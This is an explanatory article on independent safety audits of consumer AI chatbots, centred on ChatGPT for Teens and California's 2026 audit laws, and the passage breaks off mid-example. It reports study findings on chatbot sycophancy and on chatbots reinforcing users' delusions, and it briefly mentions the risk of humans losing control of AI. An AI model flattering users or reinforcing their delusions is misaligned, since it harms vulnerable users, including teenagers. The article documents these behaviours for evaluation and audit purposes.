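# Independent safety audits and public safety reports for consumer AI products

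## What a safety audit of a consumer AI product is

In an independent safety audit of a consumer AI product, an outside body checks a chatbot, companion app or similar product against written requirements and reports the result to people who cannot check for themselves. The practice comes from older trades such as accounting, where accountants go through a company's books so that investors don't have to take the directors' word for the profits. It is still new for AI. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) found that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

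### The parts of the product

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026, is a bundle of settings, prompts, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "may concern self-harm") and interface features. ChatGPT switches these on for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to someone aged 13 to 17. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research arm of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes it as "not a separate app or model". The model, the trained network that turns a message into a reply, is one of several parts of the product.

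Some of the product's other parts are instructions. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised that the chatbot would not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Outsiders cannot see how much of this behavior OpenAI trains into the model and how much it prompts with hidden text at the start of each conversation. There is also a filter for sensitive content, on by default, which a parent may be able to turn off but the teenager cannot.

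None of this applies until the system has classified the user as a teenager. Some users give a teenager's date of birth. For the rest, ChatGPT estimates their age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals it uses: general topics of conversation, times of day, patterns of use, and the age of the account. OpenAI concedes on the same page that the prediction "is not perfect". An adult wrongly classified as a minor can send a selfie or an identity document to an outside verification firm.

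The product also has memory, which is on by default in most places, so a reply in November may depend on something the teenager wrote in June. Parental alerts are the part of the product furthest from the model. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes how they work. The parent and teenager connect their accounts, and alerts may take a few hours to become available. If a conversation raises a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, specially trained human reviewers evaluate it before any alert goes out. The parent then receives the alert by email, text or push notification. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts, though the parent is notified of the unlinking.

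A consumer AI product can be unsafe even if its model is faultless. The system could mistake a 14-year-old for an adult and provide the adult experience, or a reviewer with too long a queue could pass on a warning too late. Testing the model by grading its answers to questions would not reveal either problem.

### Why a test of the model is not a test of the product

Most testers reach a model through its API (application programming interface), which software developers use to send it text directly. This method is cheap and easy to automate. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations on subjects such as suicide, unsafe medical advice and unhealthy reliance, using 18 chatbot APIs. About half of the conversations included a prompt stating that the user was 13 to 17 and telling the chatbot to put the teenager's safety first. This is a sensible way to compare chatbots under similar conditions,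 but the prompt only imitates a teen mode, because the test has no age estimate, no linked parent and nobody to alert.

An AI system can score differently through its API than through its chat window. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems responded to identical prompts sent both ways. The prompts came from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat window, but some gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower there on a benchmark that measures sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In that test, the chatbot reads one person's account of a dispute, then a version with the moral roles reversed, and loses marks if it sides with the writer both times.

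Wang and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving the API publicly circulated copies of the products' hidden instructions. Across the five systems for which they had copies, the average difference in accuracy fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that the API and the product used the same version of each model, so some of the gap may come from different models rather than from the layers around them. Either way, an auditor who tests the API is testing something other than what the public uses.

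Nor can a tester simply mark API results down by a few points. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user drifted into conspiracy theories, mania or delusion. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and ran the other way, with the chat window worse. When the team tested the same API endpoint two months apart, the behaviour had reversed, which is a good reason for any audit to record the date and version of what it tested. (Fourteen scenarios make a small sample, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, though the main results held whoever did the grading.)

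A product's safety results can also depend on whether it is tested through its API, typed chat or voice interface. *Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok with a short account of a quarrel that ended in an injury, repeated 30 times through each interface. All four told the user to get medical care every time through the API and in typed chat. By voice, Claude and Gemini did so 25 times out of 30, GPT 21 times and Grok 10. None of the four ever asked through the API whether the user was safe, but Gemini asked 28 times in typed chat. An API test alone would therefore have overstated how reliably the products recommend medical care by voice and, for most of them, understated how often they ask about safety. The study used only one story, and the model versions differed between interfaces, so the exact rates should not carry much weight.

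Model tests can still be useful. Many makers of companion apps rent their model from a larger company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit of such a maker is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model.

### Six activities that people call audits

Much of the work called an "audit" of AI would not count as one in accounting. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of AI systems, uses three conditions: an independent auditor, adherence to an established standard, and an examination of the whole system. Most of the audits in the review had no external, independent auditor, fewer than 5% referred to an established standard, and about two-thirds were concepts or proposals. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) adds that some researchers use the word for narrow technical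 tests, while others use it for assessments of the entire process of building and releasing a system.

In practice six different things go by the name, and they differ in who starts them and in what the examiner gets to see.

- In internal testing, the operator (the company that offers the product to the public) examines its own work, as OpenAI does when it publishes its under-18 evaluations.
- In invited outside testing, the operator lets specialists in on agreed terms: the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and, as Brundage and colleagues recount, found problems that developers then fixed.
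- In uninvited testing, campaigners or journalists open accounts like any customer, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did before it rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026.
- In certification, a body checks a company against a published standard and issues a certificate, for instance under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation.
- In government inspection, officials use legal powers to look for themselves: under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can inspect the premises of a very large online platform.
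- In a third-party audit against criteria, a body that neither built the product nor answers to those who did examines it against stated requirements and gives a conclusion, as auditors of those same platforms must under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024).

These categories overlap, since a certificate normally rests on an audit of some kind, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge what to trust. Uninvited testers are independent of the operator and can prove that a failure happened, but they usually cannot show why it happened or how often it happens across millions of users. Invited testers may see more, but Brundage and colleagues point out that the developer can substantially influence when they test, what they test and what they publish.

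### Operator, auditor, reader

An audit involves three parties: the operator, the auditor, and the reader of the report, who may be a parent, a school, a regulator or an insurer. Readers need an audit because they cannot see the operator's data. OpenAI can count how many conversations its systems flagged last month, how many of those the reviewers dismissed and how long each alert took, while a parent can count only the alerts that arrived. The Youth AI Safety Institute criticised ChatGPT's record of referring teenagers to crisis services. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's response that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching under-18s. OpenAI may be right, but people outside the company could not check its claim without an auditor who had access to the data.

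The parental alerts illustrate the basic terms of an audit. The *criteria* are the written requirements or company promises against which the auditor judges the product. One could be OpenAI's statement that trained reviewers evaluate serious self-harm concerns before an alert goes out. A *control* is a process or technical measure the operator uses to prevent, detect or respond to harm, in this case the flagging system and the reviewers. A *finding* is a result together with its evidence and the criterion it bears on. For example, the auditor might sample 200 conversations that should have reached a reviewer and establish that only 150 did (the numbers are invented). The *opinion* is the auditor's overall conclusion on whether the operator met the criteria. In the EU's platform audits, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

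Without agreed criteria, two parties can accept the same facts and still disagree about the result. Teenagers can leave the "Study Hours" a parent has scheduled in ChatGPT. The Youth AI Safety Institute counted this as a failed control, while OpenAI told Fried that the flexibility was deliberate. More testing won't settle the disagreement, because it is about what the feature is for.

*Assurance* is how confident an audit entitles its reader to be in its conclusion. It depends on how much the auditor checked directly and how much the auditor took on the operator's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade it. An auditor who traced 200 conversations through the system provides far more assurance than one who only read the policy on alerts, even if both write "criteria met".

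An *independent* auditor must be free of interests and pressures that would bias its judgement, and must also look free of them to a sensible outsider. To judge how things look, the code of ethics of ICAEW (2026), the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, requires members to apply a "reasonable and informed third party test", which means considering what someone who knew the relevant facts would conclude. An auditor can meet one requirement without meeting the other. The Youth AI Safety Institute declares full editorial independence, and discloses that part of its money comes from industry, including makers of some technologies it evaluates. Its verdict on ChatGPT for Teens was about as harsh as its scale allows, so it is hard to argue that the money softened that verdict. A parent could still reasonably wonder whether money had influenced a milder verdict on another funder's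 product.

Besides money, closeness to a company can bias its auditors. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators within AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

### An audit and a public safety report

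A public safety report, published by the operator or an outsider, covers a product's risks, tests, safeguards and incidents. The most familiar kind is the system card, which a developer issues with a new model or product. The operator writes the system card and chooses what to examine, whereas an audit gives the auditor's judgment of whether the operator met certain criteria.

Readers of a report with no audit behind it have to trust the operator's choice of what to include. OpenAI's under-18 evaluations, for example, measure how its models respond in difficult conversations about topics such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence. The areas named in its announcement do not include whether an alert reaches a parent or how many children the age estimate misses. More disclosure would help, but Brundage and colleagues argue that it can never be enough by itself, because some of the relevant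 details are legitimately confidential and many need an expert to interpret them. An auditor can examine the confidential details without the operator having to publish them.

If the auditor's opinion goes only to the operator's board, a parent learns nothing from it. If the operator publishes only that the opinion was "positive", the parent still doesn't know which risks the criteria covered or what the product does when a safeguard fails. A public safety report also gives the auditor specific claims to verify and lets others hold the operator to them. Kirgis and colleagues cite legal filings from 2025 that used OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT-5 as evidence of inadequate testing. EU law requires very large platforms to publish the audit report itself within three months of the audit's completion.

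### The order of the work

1. A mandate comes first. A legislature (in California, through Adam's Law), a regulator, a court or the operator's own board requires the audit and states its purpose.
2. Next someone fixes the scope: which product, which versions and users, which criteria, and what the auditor may see.
3. Appointment follows scope, because an operator who hires first can shop for a firm that is content to examine less.
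4. The auditor then tests the product as users meet it, along with the controls and records behind it.
5. From the findings the auditor forms an opinion and states how much assurance it carries.
6. Publication puts the opinion, and enough of the evidence to make sense of it, in front of the reader.
7. Supervision comes last. Another body examines the auditor's work, if necessary by repeating part of it, and can stop a careless or compliant auditor from taking on the next audit.

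## What California's audit laws of 2026 require

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed three laws on AI audits. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, requires outside audits of companion chatbots that children can use. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for those on it. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as having special expertise. As of July, California had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, despite numerous attempts, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

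Legislators changed all three bills heavily over the summer, and the results do not fit together well. Adam's Law has two versions of its audit section, and the version with stricter rules for auditors will not apply.

### Which chatbots and which companies

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses the definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, a 2025 California law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026) explains that the definition covers any AI system that converses in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, video game features and stand-alone voice speakers.

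SB 1119 probably covers ChatGPT and Gemini. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, states that general-purpose chatbots can also be companion chatbots. TechNet, a trade association, criticized the bill for this breadth.

The duties apply to the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California. Colleges and employers are exempt for chatbots they offer only for education or work. A child is anyone under 18. Operators must identify children using an age bracket that phones and computers will begin sending to apps in 2027, with a fallback where that fails. Instead of sorting users by age, an operator can give everyone the child protections.

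The audit requirement in Adam's Law covers only operators that allow children to use their products. Companies that bar children must still determine their users' ages and publish a high-level description of how they do it. Character.AI, a companion app facing several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, announced a ban on under-18s in 2025. The law does not require an auditor to check whether a ban like that keeps children out.

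### The duties an auditor checks

From July 1, 2027, an operator must carry out a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. A modification is substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. A chatbot already on the market needs no assessment until its next substantial modification, which for most products will come soon.

The assessment covers four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must summarize its evaluations of each, cite the public benchmarks and research it drew on, and describe any tests of its own and any child-safety experts it consulted. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify that, which is a useful rule because benchmark scores obtained through an API can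 be a poor guide to the product. The operator must then take and document measures that reasonably reduce the risks it found. It does not have to publish the assessment, only a "child safety policy" that describes its protections in general terms.

Operators that admit children also owe them a long list of specific protections:

- The operator needs a crisis protocol that refers children to a suicide hotline or similar service. If it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a streamlined way to reach a crisis line.
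- Memory of past conversations and push notifications are off by default. Sessions stop at one hour and total use at two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and looser rules on memory apply at 16 and 17.
- The operator takes "reasonable measures" against fourteen kinds of behavior, including encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and telling a child to hide the chatbot from parents.
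- The operator may not sell children's personal information, or use it to target advertising at them in conversation.
- The operator tests its safety features with children and parents by January 1, 2028, and every two years after that, and gives outsiders a way to report incidents.

Some of these duties are easy to audit. For example, an auditor can check whether the one-hour limit is on by default. ChatGPT for Teens has memory on by default in most places, so if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, OpenAI will have to change that default for Californians aged 13 to 15. Other duties need a threshold that the law doesn't set. One of the fourteen behaviors is flattery "disproportionate to the context". The operator only has to take reasonable measures, so one excessively flattering reply doesn't necessarily put it in breach.

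An operator can satisfy the crisis rule with just a hotline button, and it does not have to tell the parent until it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed.

### When audits happen, and what a breach costs

The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's public release, whichever is later. A chatbot released in early 2028 could therefore be available to children for most of a year before any audit. Audits then recur every two years. An extra audit is due before any substantial modification if the operator's own risk assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children, so in practice the operator decides whether it needs one.

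One audit can cover a set of comparable chatbots, and an audit done for another law counts if its scope is substantially similar. Until January 1, 2032, operators with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous calendar year are exempt from the audit section but must comply with the rest of the law. A startup's companion app could therefore go unaudited until then, even if it is very popular with 14-year-olds.

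The law defines the audit as an assessment of the operator's internal controls, processes and systems. The auditor reports whether the operator has established policies and practices to comply and has adhered to them. The report must also document the testing of the operator's safeguards, but the law does not explicitly require the auditor to do the testing. An auditor could apparently meet the requirement by reading the operator's own test records without using the app. The auditor is entitled to all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit, though the operator may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read it on the premises.

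Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If a time limit failed for a hypothetical 10,000 children, the maximum penalty for negligence would be $50 million. It is much less clear how a court would count the children affected by a missed audit. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over breaches of the main protections, but not over a breach of the audit section.

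### Who sees the result

The full report stays with the operator, which must keep an unredacted copy while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward. Within 30 business days of receiving the report, the operator must send the Attorney General a summary of the auditor's findings on policies, safeguards, internal controls and any material deviations from the law. A responsible officer must attest that the summary is accurate, though expressly not under penalty of perjury.

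The public gets only a high-level summary of the audit results, which the operator must post within 90 days. The law doesn't require the summary to include anything else, so a parent may learn little more than that the audit took place and went well.

The Attorney General can request the full report "for cause". The operator then has 30 business days to hand it over and may redact trade secrets and private information. The Attorney General must keep the report confidential but can use it for enforcement. But the best evidence of cause may be in the report itself. Without it, the Attorney General must rely on the operator's summary, press reports, or consumer complaints. The office must open a channel for those complaints by January 1, 2028.

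### Which version of section 21814 applies

Adam's Law contains two versions of section 21814, which sets out the audit rules. The first applies only if AB 1405 does not become law and take effect by January 1, 2027, and the second applies only if it does.

AB 1405 meets the condition for the second version of section 21814 to apply. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the Secretary of State chaptered the bill, meaning entered it among the year's statutes, on September 9, 2026. The bill has no urgency clause, which would have brought it into force at once, and it sets no general starting date. California laws of that kind normally take effect on January 1 of the following year. For AB 1405 that is January 1, 2027, the last day the condition allows.

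The condition in Adam's Law concerns only when AB 1405 takes effect, and a law can be in effect before the duties in it start. A lawyer might still object that the main duties in AB 1405 begin only in 2029, and that one clause refers to the act's "effective dates" in the plural.

The second version omits most of the first version's text on auditors, presumably because AB 1405 was meant to cover it. AB 1405 covers some of it and adds a few things.

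| Subject | First version of section 21814 (will not apply) | AB 1405, for registered auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to the operator | Neither may have a financial interest in the other | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence |
| Fee | May not depend on the result | May be "reasonable compensation"; no express ban on tying it to the result |
| Conflicts of interest | The report discloses them and the auditor's way of managing them | No disclosure in the report |
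| Team and method | The report lists the personnel and describes the method | The report gives scope, objectives and supporting evidence; the auditor files its standard procedure with the state |
| Signature | The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury | The auditor signs a statement that the audit followed AB 1405 |
| Limits of the audit | No rule | The report describes what the auditor did not assess and what evidence was missing |

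Under the version of Adam's Law that applies, an auditor who signs a false report risks removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General. Auditors no longer sign under penalty of perjury, although the official digest at the head of the law still says they do.

The bigger problem is that the rules in AB 1405 bind only registered auditors, and nobody has to register until January 1, 2029, the date by which existing chatbots need their first audit. An operator can therefore meet the deadline with an unregistered auditor, to whom neither column of the table applies. Adam's Law requires an "independent third-party auditor" but does not define "independent." The state could open the register early, and licensed accountants have their own professional rules. Otherwise, that undefined term will be the only safeguard of auditors' independence in the first round of audits, which will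 cover the largest companies.

An operator that wants people to believe its first audit can make up for the missing rules in its contract with the auditor. The contract can include the first version's rules on fees, conflicts, personnel and method, and AB 1405's rule on describing the audit's limits.

### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

AB 1405 applies to any audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with California law, so it covers much more than chatbots. The state's Government Operations Agency must set up the register of auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering. The agency expects the program to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

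Registration is much weaker than a license because the act sets no examination or minimum qualification, and the agency must state prominently that a listing is not an endorsement. An applicant supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure naming the standards it applies. People can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate and remove an auditor, after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

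Registered auditors may not audit their own work, such as a safeguard they helped design. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the audited company in the matter under audit. Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while working on the audit. The audit team must collectively have the necessary expertise. The auditor must keep its evidence for at least ten years and may not retaliate against employees who report violations. For each deficiency, the report should suggest measures that would reasonably fix it, where appropriate.

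Licensed accountants must also register, but they count as meeting AB 1405's independence rules if they comply with California's accountancy law and with the code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Accountants who comply with these also count as meeting the rules on report contents, provided their reports address the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the rules, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. In its comments on Adam's Law, the accountants' state society had argued that assurance work on AI already fell within their profession.

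### SB 813 and the weight of an audit in court

SB 813 adds a tier of auditors above the register but doesn't require companies to hire them. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating these "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

The criteria must address technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. A designated organization can accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result. AB 1405 does not expressly ban such result-dependent fees. Each organization reports every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on any funding changes that could affect its independence. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or ending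 a designation, for instance after a material misrepresentation in an audit report.

In a lawsuit over harm, SB 813 also makes the fact of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" if the auditor worked to a standard that the agency identified under the act. For example, if a family sues an operator over a chatbot's part in their child's self-harm, the operator can cite the audit as evidence that it took care, and the family can argue that the audit missed the fault or that the operator ignored its findings.

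An earlier version of SB 813 would have given operators far more legal protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a bill under which the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI products, and developers of certified products would be presumed not liable for harm. By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission that would write two levels of safety standards, and legislators dropped that proposal too.

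### What the other drafts contained

The April and June 2026 drafts of Adam's Law required an audit every year. The Attorney General was to write regulations on who could serve as an auditor, how to secure auditors' independence and what their reports had to contain. The reports would have gone to the Attorney General automatically, and qualified researchers could have studied anonymized audit data. An annual public report would have summarized each audit, letting parents compare products.

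The successive digests collected by CalMatters (2026) show that legislators first removed the annual public report and later the automatic delivery of audit reports. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that wanted a stronger bill, had itself recommended auditing every two years, so not every change was a concession to industry.

The final law also narrowed the risk assessment. The June draft would have required operators to consider differences between age groups, the known vulnerabilities of children, and data from actual use of the chatbot. The final law mentions none of these. The omission of usage data matters most to an auditor, because a company's records of real conversations can reveal failures that its tests missed.

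The main cut to AB 1405 was its cooling-off period for auditors. The 2025 draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final act lets them start as soon as the audit ends. The draft also made registration compulsory from January 1, 2027, which would have brought every audit under Adam's Law within AB 1405's rules. Amendments of August 25, 2026, two weeks before the act became law, moved that date to 2029.

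### The objection that standards are not ready

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called AB 1405 premature. They argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, enough qualified people and a clear system of oversight. As a result, they said, audits would be costly and inconsistent and could damage trust in auditing. In a joint letter with technology associations, the Chamber described the field as "virtually non-existent". It also opposed the audits in Adam's Law, citing the expense of the audits that European law requires of large platforms.

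Supporters of AB 1405 first replied that the bill does not require anyone to undergo an audit. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of a Senate hearing, attributes this argument to the bill's sponsor. The argument was good in 2025 but became much weaker once Adam's Law began to require audits.

Legislative staff made a better argument in an analysis on the CalMatters page. They pointed out that auditing firms already existed, largely because of New York City's law on hiring tools, and that companies' testing of their own AI was just as unregulated. They expected standards to develop through practice. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, wanted independent experts to set standards that could adapt as the technology changed. Unlike the Chamber, the AI company Anthropic supported AB 1405.

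The Chamber was right that appropriate audit standards were lacking. Legislators effectively conceded this in AB 1405, which holds auditors to widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But waiting would not have produced standards, and the final laws leave it unclear who will write them. The Chamber's coalition had objected to letting the Attorney General define the role of audits, saying this was the Legislature's job. Legislators then removed the Attorney General's regulations without writing detailed standards of their own. The Government Operations Agency may adopt professional standards for registered auditors, but it doesn't have to.

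### Other mandates and proposals

Adam's Law grew partly out of a California ballot measure proposed in January 2026 by OpenAI, which the law may regulate, and Common Sense Media, the parent of the Youth AI Safety Institute. The measure, called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, included age checks, risk assessments and audits. Other child-safety groups objected to its contents and to bypassing the Legislature. Children Now, an advocacy group, found "numerous loopholes" in it. The two sponsors halted the campaign, and SB 1119 built on the measure's framework.

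Outside California, the main proposals concern developers of the most powerful models rather than consumer products. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 and sent it to Governor JB Pritzker, who had signaled that he would sign it. The bill requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to get annual independent audits of their plans for catastrophic risks. The required contents of the audit reports closely resemble those in the first version of section 21814, including conflict-of-interest disclosures and the lead auditor's signature.

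U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require large developers to hire federally licensed verification organizations twice a year and give them unredacted records and access to staff. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI would prefer federal requirements too, though the company called California's laws a step in the right direction.

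### A timeline for one large operator

Suppose an operator with revenue well above $500 million, whose companion chatbot already has teenage users in California, receives its first audit report on December 1, 2028.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The duty to determine users' ages begins. AB 1405 takes effect, which brings in the second version of section 21814. SB 243's rules for known minors, such as a break reminder every three hours, lapse six months before their replacements start. |
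| July 1, 2027 | The child protections and advertising limits begin. From now on the operator needs a risk assessment before each new or substantially modified release. |
| By January 1, 2028 | The operator tests its safety features with children and parents. The Attorney General opens a complaints channel, and the state publishes its criteria for verification organizations. |
| During 2028 | The operator appoints an auditor, who may be unregistered, and the audit takes place. |
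| December 1, 2028 | The operator receives the full report. |
| January 1, 2029 | The deadline for the first audit passes. From this date only registered auditors may do the work. |
| Mid-January 2029 | The operator's summary is due at the Attorney General's office. |
| March 1, 2029 | The high-level summary is due on the operator's website. |
| Late 2030 | The second audit is due, from a registered auditor. It comes sooner if a risk assessment shows that a substantial modification would increase the risk to children. |
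| January 1, 2032 | The exemption for operators with revenue below $500 million ends. |

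## Deciding what the audit covers and what the auditor may see

Adam's Law requires an audit of the operator's controls but doesn't set most of the standards for passing it. Somebody has to write down which product the audit covers, how well each safeguard must work and which records the auditor may open. If the operator makes these choices alone, it can define an audit it is sure to pass.

### Versions, markets and users

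An operator usually runs many versions of a product at once, so a scope that names only "ChatGPT" or "our app" is too vague. It can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor passes the best-known or best-behaved system and readers assume the others would pass too. For a chatbot, the scope should name the model, the hidden instructions, the filter settings, the free and paid tiers, the languages and the dates of testing. It should also name the interfaces, because Lee and colleagues found that chatbots recommended medical care less reliably by voice than in typed chat. An audit of typed chat alone therefore can't support a claim about the whole product.

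Settings also vary by location. From July 2027, a companion chatbot could have memory off by default for a 14-year-old in California and on for a 14-year-old in Texas. The crisis message also depends on location, because users need a hotline number they can call from where they are.

An operator could limit the audit to people under 18, the only users Adam's Law protects, but an adult in a suicidal crisis needs a working referral as much as a teenager does. Teenagers whom the product misclassifies as adults are easy to overlook because they appear as adults in the operator's statistics. The audit should also include ordinary adults, mainly to check for overreaction, since a chatbot that answered every sad remark with a hotline number would score very well on self-harm but be nearly useless.

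### Turning harms into criteria

Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks that audits should cover. Adam's Law uses the phrase "severe psychological or emotional harm". An auditor cannot test for harms described this broadly. A testable criterion specifies the users, the situation, what the product must do, how often it must do it and who judges. Two auditors with the same evidence should then reach the same answer.

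The numbers in these examples are invented. A real threshold would also depend on how many conversations the auditor can run.

| Harm | Vague aim | Testable criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Support users in distress | When a test user describes a plan to hurt themselves, the chatbot gives a crisis line that works in the user's country and no information about methods, in at least 99 of 100 conversations. Half of the conversations reach this point only after 40 messages. |
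| Sexual content | Keep it age-appropriate | On teenage accounts, the chatbot produces no sexual role-play in 500 attempts, including attempts that begin as fiction or homework. |
| Emotional dependence | Encourage healthy use | When a teenager says goodbye, the chatbot does not plead, act hurt or start a new topic, in at least 98 of 100 conversations. |
| Delusion | Do not reinforce false beliefs | Over 20 messages from a user who feels increasingly watched, the chatbot never confirms the belief and suggests outside help by the tenth message, in at least 95 of 100 conversations. |
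| Dangerous advice | Give reliable health information | The chatbot recommends urgent care in at least 98% of cases that a panel of doctors rated urgent, and in no more than 10% of those it rated harmless. |
| Privacy | Respect users' data | After a user deletes a memory, the chatbot does not use it in any of 200 later conversations, and the operator's databases no longer hold it after 30 days. |
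| Fraud | Protect users from scams | Shown 200 genuine scam messages, the chatbot warns the user about at least 95%. It never asks for a password or card number. |

Emotional dependence is the hardest of these to measure because it develops over months, while the criterion covers what a chatbot does in one conversation. A chatbot could say goodbye gracefully every time and still have teenage users who talk to it until 3 a.m. An auditor with usage records could add a criterion for late-night use, such as the share of teenage accounts active after midnight on school nights.

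Next, the auditor can match each safeguard, such as the age estimate, the teen instructions, the content filter, the time limits and the alerts, to the harm it should prevent. A harm with no safeguard is already a finding. The auditor should also collect the operator's promises from its help pages, advertising and published policies. If the operator wants the audit to leave out a feature it advertises to parents, it should have to explain why.

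Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need the freedom to define their own measures, instead of only validating the ones the company prefers. They also recommend setting the questions and pass marks before anyone knows the results. This avoids the temptation to lower a 95% pass mark after the product scores 93%.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science doesn't yet support talk of "auditing" AI companies, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute. This is a serious problem for the risk Cotra discusses, that humans could lose control of AI. Consumer products are easier to audit. For example, an outsider could refute the claim "The chatbot will not use romantic language with under-18s" in an afternoon.

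### From a promise to parents to a written criterion

Suppose an operator promises that "parents are alerted when a teen is at risk". Nearly every word of this needs a decision.

"Parents" means only parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. This limit is reasonable, but the auditor should report what share of teenage accounts have a linked parent. "Alerted" could mean that the operator sent a message, that the message arrived or that the parent read it. Arrival is the fairest test because the operator can't make a parent read the message.

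The audit should measure response time from when a teenager sends a message. If it measures from when a human reviewer opens the case, the message can wait in the queue for twelve hours without counting as late.

"At risk" is the vaguest part. OpenAI's alerts cover serious concerns about self-harm and disordered eating, but "serious" still leaves room for argument. The operator's own classifier can't settle it, because the classifier is one of the things under test. Clinicians from outside the company could decide instead, using a written definition. The result might read:

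> In at least 95% of cases, an alert reaches the parent linked to a teenage account through at least one channel within 60 minutes of the first message that expresses a current intention or plan to self-harm. This applies to every teenage account with a linked parent, at all hours and in every supported language. Two clinicians who do not work for the operator decide which conversations count as cases, using a sample that includes conversations the system did not flag.

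The last sentence is important because an auditor who looks only at flagged conversations can find out whether the reviewers were slow or careless, but not how many teenagers the system missed.

The criterion should also be paired with a limit on false alarms, since an operator could otherwise meet it by alerting parents to everything. For example, the audit could require the clinicians to agree that at least 80% of alerts were warranted. A needless alert can tell a parent something the teenager said in confidence, and sometimes that parent is part of the problem. If reviewers may withhold an alert that would endanger the teenager, they should record the reason so that the auditor can tell a deliberate decision from an oversight.

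The 60-minute and 95% figures are arbitrary. The operator will probably suggest figures close to its current performance, which would guarantee a pass. It would be better to ask clinicians how quickly a parent must be alerted for the alert to help, and then check whether the operator can do it that quickly.

### How a narrow scope produces a clean result

Suppose 1,000 teenagers tell a chatbot in one month that they plan to hurt themselves. The system recognizes 900 of them as teenagers, and 300 of those have a linked parent. It flags 270 of the 300. Reviewers approve 240 alerts, and 228 arrive within the hour.

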